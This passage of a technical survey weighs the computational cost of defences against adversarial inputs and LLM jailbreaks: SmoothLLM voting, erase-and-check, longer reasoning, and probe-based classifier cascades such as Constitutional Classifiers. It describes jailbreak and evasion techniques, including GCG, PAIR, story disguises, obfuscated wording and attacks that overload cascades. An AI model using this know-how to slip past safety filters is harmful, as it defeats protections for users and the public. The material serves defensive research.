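- Other software uses half of the GPU during the remaining 18 milliseconds, which leaves the equivalent of 9 for the defence.
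- NVIDIA's timings are for 8-bit precision, and 16-bit takes 37% longer, as in the forum post.
- The classifier remains accurate on noisy images after quantisation.
- A shared trunk accounts for 80% of each pass.
- The heads benefit from batching as much as the whole network does.

Each row of the table adds one improvement to the row above it.

| Configuration | Copies in 9 ms |
|---|---|
| PyTorch, one copy at a time | 0 |
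| Optimised software, 16-bit, one copy at a time | 10 |
| Batches of eight | 24 |
| 8-bit precision | 32 |
| Shared trunk | 152 |

With 32 copies and two competing classes, PREDICT returns an answer if at least 26 agree. If the system used ten copies to choose the class and the other 22 to certify it, it could prove a radius of at most 0.61σ.

With 152 copies, PREDICT needs about 97 to agree. A certificate could reach 1.67σ_f / L, but only if the designer bounds the trunk's sensitivity. Without that bound, the extra 120 copies make the vote more decisive but give no guarantee against changes to the image. The 32-copy vote with noise in the input therefore seems safer for an ordinary network.

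Power limits could nearly halve these numbers. In NVIDIA's low-power test, the board used 23.6 watts and its highest rate fell to 55% of normal. At that speed, the defence would have time to run 16 copies with noise in the input, or 80 with a shared trunk.

A driving system also has to locate objects, which usually takes much more computation than naming them. NVIDIA lists 11.67 milliseconds per image for RetinaNet, an object detector, on the same board. That is more than the 9 milliseconds available, so the defence could not run one extra copy. With the whole GPU and the full 33 milliseconds, it could run four copies at the detector's highest rate of 149 images per second.

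## Voting over altered copies of a prompt in language models

Language models can use the same kind of vote as image classifiers, with random character changes to the prompt in place of Gaussian noise. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this defence against machine-generated strings that make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Changing a few characters often stops such a string from working but usually leaves the request readable.

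### How SmoothLLM votes

SmoothLLM takes a number of copies N and a percentage q.

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a random q% of the characters in each.
2. Generate an answer to every copy.
3. Run a judge on each answer. It returns 1 for a jailbreak (an answer that complies with a harmful request) and 0 otherwise.
4. Calculate the vote V, and return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with it.

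The vote is

V = 1 if (1/N) Σⱼ JB(LLM(Qⱼ)) > γ, and V = 0 otherwise,

where Qⱼ is the jth altered copy, JB is the judge and γ is normally ½. With ten copies, an attack has to succeed on at least six. Otherwise the user receives one of the other answers, usually a refusal.

The original tests used GCG, an automated search for harmful strings published in 2023. Without a defence, it succeeded on 98% of requests to the language model Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. Both rates fell below 1% with more than six copies and randomly swapped characters. Two copies with 10% of characters swapped reduced the rates to 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2.

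If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, the vote defeats it with probability

Σₜ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

If each copy has a probability α = 0.8 of disrupting the attack, the defence's probability of success is 96% with two copies and 99.4% with ten. At α = 0.4, it is 64% with two and 37% with ten, so adding copies makes the defence worse when most of them fail to disrupt the attack.

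To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails if at least k characters of its string are changed. The attacked Llama 2 prompts averaged 168 characters, and the string made up 96 of them. If k is 5, changing 5% of the prompt defeats the attack about half the time, and changing 10% does so about 99% of the time. The guarantee is weaker than a certified radius because nobody knows k for a new attack.

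Changing more characters also makes harmless questions harder to read. PIQA is a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, so guessing would score 50%. Llama 2 scored 76.7% on it without the defence and 64.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters swapped.

SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request until it gets an answer. With ten copies, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. An attack in plain language can survive typing errors because the model can still understand it, as it can a harmless question with similar errors.

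### Later evaluations

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and later tests have been less favourable. *SecurityLingua* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM reduced the average attack success rate from 35% to 7% across several attacks and models, but significantly increased latency.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested SmoothLLM on Qwen2.5-72B in *DoubtProbe*. The average attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 0.4%, but the defended system refused 96.4% of harmless requests and took about 14 times as long as the undefended model. Both teams were proposing competing defences, so neither had much reason to find the best settings for SmoothLLM.

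The judge might be causing the refusals. In the original GCG tests, it only checked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any answer without one as a jailbreak. That works when every test request is harmful, but on ordinary traffic, a system that blocked every answer the judge counted as a jailbreak would block nearly everything.

It remains unclear how well the method resists an adaptive attacker. Robey and colleagues adapted GCG to target an approximation of their defence and found that the adapted attack was no stronger than ordinary GCG. One unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of robustness, because other defences did badly against the adapted searches by Nasr and colleagues.

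Later methods change the wording or meaning of the prompt instead of single characters. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) compares its method with one of these, SemanticSmooth, and includes a version of the PAIR attack that targets the defended model directly. Rewording may preserve harmless requests better, but if a language model does it, the new prompt has to be generated before the answer. At 50 tokens per second, generating a 100-token rewrite adds two seconds.

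### Why copies of a prompt cost more

An image classifier gives its answer after one forward pass. A language model generates one token per pass, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes, and ten such answers take about 5,000. The overhead factor is still about ten, but voting also prevents a chat assistant from displaying each word as soon as the model generates it, as it normally would. SmoothLLM can't display anything until the vote determines which answer it will return.

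At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds to generate. The basic procedure judges the answers to all the copies before it votes, so the first word arrives at least 10 seconds late even if the copies run in parallel at full speed, and one unusually long answer can extend the wait. If ten copies run one after another, the delay is 100 seconds. With enough parallel capacity, the user gets the complete answer about as soon as without a defence, but can't start reading it while it is being generated.

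Running the copies as a batch adds little time if the chip has spare capacity. With Vicuna on an A100, the character-swapping version of SmoothLLM took 3.66 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.21 with ten. With Llama 2 on an A6000, the time rose from 3.30 to 4.36 seconds. Yin and colleagues allowed only one request at a time, which probably explains much of the 14-fold slowdown they reported.

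Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker does most of the computation, since GCG makes about 256,000 queries to find one string. That is 25,600 times as many as a vote over ten copies requires, a difference of just over four orders of magnitude, although they describe it as five to six orders. The comparison also covers only one request, and an attacker may be able to reuse the string on many.

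#### Why the copies cannot share stored computation

Before generating an answer, a language model processes the prompt and stores intermediate results for each token. The results for a token depend on that token and everything before it. If two prompts begin with the same 900 tokens, a server can process those tokens once and use the stored results for both. After the first difference, it has to process each prompt separately, even if the remaining text is identical.

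When a defence randomly selects 10% of a prompt's characters to swap, the first selected character is on average about the tenth, so the copies usually start to differ near the beginning. The model can therefore reuse little of its work between copies, and ten copies of a 1,000-token prompt require it to process almost 10,000 tokens. The copies can still share stored results for the operator's fixed instructions if these come before the user's text and the defence leaves them unchanged.

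Changing a single continuous patch would allow the copies to share more computation. If the patch covers 10% of the prompt and its position is random, the text before it makes up 45% of the prompt on average. But patches protect less than swaps. In the two-copy test, GCG succeeded on 39.8% of Vicuna requests with patches, compared with 13.9% with swaps. Changing only the end of the prompt would save more computation, but an attacker could then put the harmful string at the beginning.

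### Erase-and-check

A defence can avoid generating complete answers by checking only the prompt. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, which looks for a harmful request hidden among added tokens.

1. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase some tokens and run the filter on what remains.
3. Repeat this for every allowed way of erasing up to d tokens.
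4. Flag the prompt if the filter flags any version of it.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure always flags the prompt if the filter recognises that request. The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives the number for a prompt of n = 100 tokens, including the check on the full prompt.

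| Mode | Position of the added tokens | Growth | Checks for d = 6 | Checks for d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | At the end | d | 7 | 21 |
| Insertion | One block anywhere | nd | 586 | 1,811 |
| Infusion | Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | 1.27 billion | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

For k separate blocks, the number of altered copies grows as (nd)ᵏ, so infusion is practical only for short prompts and very small d. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that required it.

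The certificate guarantees that the average detection rate under any such attack is at least as high as the filter's detection rate on the original harmful requests. That rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller network that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. The 100% figure comes from 120 test requests, so a true miss rate of up to about 2.5% is consistent with it. Unlike the vote in SmoothLLM, the guarantee needs no assumption about how fragile the attack is, and it holds against an adaptive attacker.

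The guarantee for erase-and-check covers only added tokens, up to a maximum of d. It doesn't apply if an attacker rewords the request, hides it in a story or adds more than d tokens. This may be why *SecurityLingua* still measured an average attack success rate of 10% with erase-and-check.

The guarantee doesn't cover harmless prompts either, and every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. In suffix mode, both filters, Llama 2 and DistilBERT, accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts. Llama 2 became less accurate in insertion mode, where it had to check many more versions. DistilBERT stayed above 98%, probably because its training included shortened versions of harmless prompts.

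### Reducing the computation

#### A smaller model

Erase-and-check ran up to 20 times as fast with DistilBERT as with Llama 2 in suffix mode, and up to 40 times as fast in insertion mode. With up to 20 erased tokens, insertion mode took 0.30 seconds per prompt on an A100. Infusion mode took 0.32 seconds for two erased tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. The test prompts must have been short, since infusion mode would need over a billion checks to cover six erased tokens in a 100-token prompt.

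A small model could answer the altered copies in SmoothLLM while the large model answers the original prompt. If the small model needs a tenth of the computation per token, ten copies and one full answer take about as much computation as two ordinary answers. The vote would then depend on the small model's reactions, which may differ from the large model's. Robey and colleagues found that GCG strings did not transfer between Vicuna and Llama 2, so the small model might refuse a request that the large model would answer, which would help the defence. But the small model might also miss a harmful request, for example one written in a code that only the large model can read.

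Yin and colleagues use a similar arrangement for their defence. The target model starts its answer while other model calls check the prompt, and the system withholds the answer until the checks finish. They report only 5% more latency than the undefended model, but this measures the time until the response is returned. The first word can still arrive much later than with an ordinary streamed answer.

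#### The first few tokens

Models often refuse in their opening words, so the judge may not need a complete answer. Suppose SmoothLLM generates 20 tokens for each of ten copies, votes, and then completes one answer of 500 tokens. It generates 200 tokens for the vote and 480 more to finish the answer, for a total of 680 instead of the 5,000 needed for ten full answers. If the copies run in parallel at 50 tokens per second each, generating the tokens for the vote takes 0.4 seconds.

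Judging only the first words of each answer would probably weaken the protection. An attacker could tell the model to apologise first and then comply, and a judge given only the apology would count the answer as safe. A model might also start cooperatively and refuse a few sentences later. The success rates from the original experiments may therefore not hold for the shorter vote. Models that reason before answering may generate a long hidden text before the first visible words, which would remove most of the saving.

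#### Stopping when the vote is decided

With ten copies and γ = ½, five safe answers or six jailbroken ones decide the vote. If all the copies agree, the defence can stop after five or six without changing the verdict. In the earlier example, running the copies one after another then takes 50 to 60 seconds instead of 100. Stopping early saves less time when the copies run in parallel, but the system no longer has to wait for the longest answers.

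Refusals are usually short, so an attacked prompt may produce five safe answers within a second or two. A harmless prompt is more likely to produce ten long answers, and the user has to wait for at least five of them. Erase-and-check also takes longer on harmless prompts, because it can stop at the first version that the filter flags but has to check every version of a prompt that it accepts.

The table compares these options for ten copies and 500-token answers, assuming a generation speed of 50 tokens per second, or 250 for the small model. It leaves out the time to process the prompt and run the judge.

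| Method | Computation relative to one answer | Delay before the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answers, one after another | 10 | 100 s |
| The same, stopping after five safe answers | 5 | 50 s |
| Complete answers in parallel | 10 | 10 s |
| Small model for the copies, in parallel | 2 | 2 s |
| First 20 tokens, in parallel | 1.4 | 0.4 s |

#### Checking only some versions

Kumar and colleagues also tested RandEC, a faster form of erase-and-check that checks only a random sample of the shortened prompts. With a 30% sample and adversarial strings of up to 20 tokens, it detected more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds. RandEC has no certificate, because the sample may leave out the shortened prompt with the whole string removed.

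The high detection rate suggests that removing part of a string was often enough for detection. An attacker could search for a string that still fools the filter after partial removal. With a 20-token string and a maximum of 20 erased tokens, only one version removes the string completely. RandEC would check that version about 30% of the time, so detection could fall to about 30% in the worst case.

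### Longer reasoning as an alternative

An operator could use the same computation to let the model reason longer before answering. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied the amount of reasoning and gave the models no extra training against the attacks.

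More reasoning helped most when the correct behaviour was unambiguous. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker told it to answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained hidden instructions. With enough reasoning, attack success rates fell towards zero in most of these settings. The models also became more resistant to a collection of known jailbreaks.

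More reasoning helped little when the policy was ambiguous, because it can't settle a case if the policy doesn't define the right answer. An automated attacker had up to 25 attempts to reword a harmful request as a general or educational question, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the automatic grader and the model's policy, since many of the reworded questions had legitimate uses.

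Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were all close to 16, so the improvement was not steady. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

The attacker can also interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and become easier to attack, though o1-preview was much more resistant to it. At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than on runs of median length. An attacker who traps the model in a long, unproductive chain of thought could therefore both delay the answer and weaken the protection.

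Ten 500-token answers take about as many generated tokens as one 500-token answer after 4,500 tokens of reasoning. The copies can run in parallel, so they delay the first word by only 10 seconds, whereas the reasoning has to run in sequence and delays it by 90 seconds. But reasoning often improves ordinary answers, while altering characters in the prompt makes them worse. The two studies used different models and attacks, so their results don't show which method gives more protection for the same computation.

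## Screening every input cheaply and examining only the suspicious ones

SmoothLLM generates ten answers even for an ordinary question about cooking, and the noise-based detectors also repeat their test on every input. A *cascade* avoids most of this work by running a light check on every input and a more computationally intensive one only on those the first check flags. This greatly reduces the average computation, but a flagged input still needs as much as before, and the protection now depends on the first check.

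### Average and worst-case cost

Suppose the first stage costs c₁ forward passes, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share r of inputs. The average extra cost per input is

c₁ + r·c₂,

and the worst case is c₁ + c₂. If the first stage costs 1% of a pass, the second is a vote over 100 noisy copies, and 1% of inputs escalate, the average is 0.01 + 0.01 × 100, or about one extra pass. The defence then roughly doubles the cost of a decision instead of multiplying it by a hundred. An escalated input still needs 100 extra passes, which take 110 milliseconds at 1.1 milliseconds each.

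In this example, the first stage accounts for only 1% of the extra computation, so making it more efficient would save almost nothing. A first stage that used 20 times as much computation would still reduce the total if it halved the number of escalations.

The median latency barely changes, because 99% of inputs never reach the second stage. MLPerf Automotive uses the 99.9th percentile, where latency includes the second stage's full running time unless the first stage escalates fewer than one frame in a thousand. At 30 frames per second, escalating 1% of frames means running the second stage about once every three seconds.

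### Attacks that the first stage misses

An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage flags a share d₁ of attacks and the second confirms a share d₂ of those, the cascade catches d₁·d₂ of all attacks, which cannot exceed d₁. If d₁ is 90% and d₂ is 95%, the cascade catches 85.5%. A first stage that flags only 20% of attacks, as the dropout detector might on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false-positive rate, limits the cascade to 20%, however many copies the second stage runs.

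The false-positive rates of the two stages multiply in the same way, which is the main advantage of a cascade. If the first stage flags 1% of harmless inputs and the second confirms 5% of those, the final false-positive rate is 0.05%. The operator can therefore set a low threshold for escalation. Escalating 5% of inputs would raise the average in the earlier example from one extra pass per input to five, but it would let fewer attacks through.

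Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. They think this happens because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first removes many false alarms and few real attacks. They warn that the advantage may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who only has to get the weaker classifier to score a prompt as clearly harmless.

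### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented cascade in commercial use protects Anthropic's Claude language models against jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier version without a cascade, in which one classifier checked every prompt and another checked every answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers reduced the attack success rate on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%. In a public test totalling about 3,700 hours, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that obtained detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

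Later attackers made the prompt and the answer look harmless when examined separately. Some scattered a request across the functions of a computer program, and others told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which processes the answer together with the prompt. This required 50% more computation, so they built two cascades to reduce it.

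The first cascade used a small language model as its first stage, which needed about a third as much compute per input as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second stage on everything, and the small model accounted for 77% of that.

The final cascade, from January 2026, replaced the small model with a *linear probe*, a short calculation on Claude's internal activations. The cascade works in three steps.

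1. The probe gives the exchange a score while Claude is generating its answer.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade used about 5.5% as much compute as running the second stage on everything, or an eighth as much as the first cascade.

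The table compares the four designs and shows how much computation each uses relative to separate prompt and answer classifiers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
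| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final cascade needs over 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts this at roughly 1% of the computation of Claude Opus 4.0. Cascading explains only part of the reduction. The first cascade reduced computation by a factor of 5.4, but the updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of three.

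If escalating 5.5% of traffic adds 1% overhead, the worst case, escalating all of it, would add about 18%, which is still less than the 23.7% that the 2025 version always added.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system processed real traffic without acting on its results. The second stage flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached it. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the 2025 version. That comparison seems generous, because the 0.38% was a statistically non-significant increase in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% for separate classifiers in the table, and the two intermediate designs refused even less.

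Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final cascade and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. A count this low could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the final cascade is more robust than the other designs. At the first cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the rate for separate classifiers, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The results do suggest that Anthropic reduced the computation by a factor of 40 without a large loss of protection.

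Anthropic built the system, ran the tests and measured all these figures itself. It also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions before testing the two cascades. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why a probe is almost free

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the system normally discards after use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

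p = sigmoid(Wᵀψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, W the weights, b a constant and p the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate how much computation is needed to screen text for Gemma 3 27B, a published model from Google. A probe on 46 layers with 4,096 activations each needs only about 377,000 operations per token, because it can use results that the protected model has already calculated. A separate classifier with four billion parameters has to process the text from the beginning, so it needs about eight billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

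A probe can also run while the model generates its answer, so it hardly delays the next token. The training procedure averages the score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one unusual token doesn't raise an alarm. The live system uses a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak tests, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past a probe that used all layers. The probe missed fewer attacks than the small language model from the first cascade and almost as few as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two language models, because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's.

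In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers of four sizes, using prompts about biological weapons. The table shows approximate compute use relative to the protected model.

| Detector | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over the whole prompt | 0.1% | Below the smallest separate classifier |
| Probe, running average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
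| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Last layer retrained as a classifier | 4.25% | About the same as the 25% classifier |

The smallest separate classifier had a computational overhead of 0.6%. Averaging over the whole prompt works badly because a long harmless text dilutes a short harmful passage. The overhead figures are partly illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. The attacks came from people targeting other detectors, so the results don't measure how well the probe detects prompts designed to fool it.

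Google's experience with Gemini is less encouraging about such attackers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google used their findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. Their cascade accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a Gemini model for classification.

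Screening prompts with a probe and sending about 8% of them to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of such a cascade at about a fiftieth of the cost of checking every prompt with Flash. If all prompts cost the same to check, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so either the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average or the two figures describe different settings.

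A simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, whereas the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3%. But when another model disguised each harmful request as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks and Flash missed 21%. The overall error understates these misses because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A cascade could catch some of these attacks by escalating more prompts, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

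### A fast path and a slow path

PARDEF, Duan and colleagues' defence against tampering with a model's stored weights, varies its amount of computation according to its own uncertainty. It takes four steps at run time.

1. Run the model five times, adding slightly different random noise to its weights each time, and average the outputs.
2. Calculate the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes.
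3. If the gap is above a threshold, return the most likely class.
4. Otherwise, run the model 25 more times with fresh noise and return the class with the most votes.

The threshold sends about 10% of inputs down the slow path when the weights are unaltered, so the average is 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7.5 passes per input. Because the passes run as a batch on a workstation graphics card, median latency rises by only 0 to 7% and the 90th percentile by 4 to 9%.

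If every query takes the slow path, latency is 3.5 to 4 times the usual median. For the largest of the six main test cases, the median was 10.8 milliseconds without the defence, 11.6 with it, and 41.9 when every query took the slow path. A 30-frame-per-second camera leaves about 33 milliseconds between frames, which is enough for the usual time but not for the slow path.

When 10% of inputs take the slow path, the 90th percentile of latency is misleading because it falls at the boundary between the two paths. The 95th percentile should already be close to the worst case.

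The extra passes improve protection. When Duan and colleagues removed this part of PARDEF from one test network, the success rates of three types of attack rose from 16–22% to 37–42%. The complete defence reduced accuracy on normal inputs by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points in the main tests. Tampering raised the share of inputs on the slow path to as much as 35.5%, which works out to an average of about 14 passes per input.

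A small gap between the scores of the top two classes seems a reasonable sign of damaged weights. Checking for one would be a poor first stage against altered inputs, because models often misclassify those with high confidence.

### Forcing inputs onto the slow path

An attacker may want to slow a system down rather than get a wrong answer from it. If a cascade escalates suspicious inputs, the attacker can slow it down by sending such inputs, even if the second stage blocks them. If it escalates uncertain inputs, the attacker can look for inputs close to the boundary between two classes.

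Gu and colleagues explain that limits on the number or size of requests often fail to stop such *latency attacks*, because a single input of ordinary size can cause a lot of computation. The final answer may also be correct, so an operator who monitors only accuracy will not notice the attack.

In the 100-copy example, the base model and the cascade together need about two passes per input. If an attacker supplies 5% of the traffic and all of those inputs escalate, the average rises to about seven passes, so the operator needs 3.5 times the capacity. The same attack on a cascade with Anthropic's compute requirements would raise its overhead from about 1% to 1.8%. A second stage that needs little compute is therefore the most reliable protection against this kind of attack.

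Delays can also accumulate. If every frame goes to a second stage that takes 110 milliseconds, the system falls 77 milliseconds further behind with each new frame. After one second of video, it is 2.3 seconds behind, and even harmless frames have to wait unless the system discards old ones. On a shared server, this may delay other users.

### Caps and rate limits

A hard cap on the work per input makes the worst case predictable. Gu and colleagues distinguish between limiting the work that enters an expensive stage and limiting the results that leave it. Only the first helps here, because a system that generates 100 answers and discards 80 has still done the work of generating all 100. The cap also weakens the decision, because a larger share of the copies must agree when there are fewer of them. If the second stage uses PREDICT with 20 copies, at least 18 must agree (90%), whereas with 100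 copies, 67 would be enough.

PARDEF might lose little from such a cap. Duan and colleagues suggest running fewer slow-path passes during sustained escalation, and in their tests protection differed only slightly between 15, 25 and 35 passes.

An operator can also limit the share of inputs sent to the second stage. If the limit is 2%, the average in the 100-copy example can't exceed about two extra passes per input. But an attacker can fill the quota with decoys and then send the real attack, so the operator has to decide how to handle flagged inputs beyond the quota. A shared quota is also unfair to harmless users whose requests look suspicious, since someone else can use up the checks that would have cleared them.

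Rate limits on each account shift more of the burden onto the user who causes it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents *AdvGuard*, which is designed to stop users from extracting a system's hidden instructions. It goes further than a rate limit by blocking the rest of a session when its final stage detects an attack. Its three stages take 33 milliseconds per query on average. Its false-positive rate was as high as 3.4% in some tests, and a false alarm at the final stage ends the conversation for a harmless user. Nayan and colleagues also do not consider attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

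Rate limits don't help much with a camera feed, because the system can't block the source of the frames. A printed pattern beside the road could make the first stage flag every frame it appears in.

### What to do at the deadline

If the second stage hasn't finished when the answer is due, the system needs a fallback rule. The simplest is to return the base model's answer, which keeps the system running. This is dangerous in a cascade because the inputs still waiting are the ones the first stage flagged as suspicious. An attacker who can delay the second stage can turn off the defence for exactly those inputs.

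The system could instead refuse or abstain, which closes that gap but lets an attacker deny service to others. Suppose a chat assistant's first stage flags 1% of harmless requests and its second confirms 5% of those, so the assistant normally refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. If an attacker overloads the second stage so that no check finishes in time, the assistant refuses the full 1%, 20 times as many. Pausing the answer until the check finishes would be less harsh, and most users would probably accept an occasional wait of a second or two.

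A car can ignore a single abstention because the next frame arrives 33 milliseconds later, but after many in a row it has to slow down or hand control to the driver. Anyone who can trigger abstentions with a printed pattern can therefore make cars brake, which is also a hazard.

A third choice is to fall back on a static defence, such as an adversarially trained model, which keeps some of the protection. The operator has to keep this second network in memory, reserve time to run it and accept its lower accuracy on clean images. Running it on every input would add about one pass, the same as the 100-copy cascade adds on average, and would leave no slow path for an attacker to trigger.
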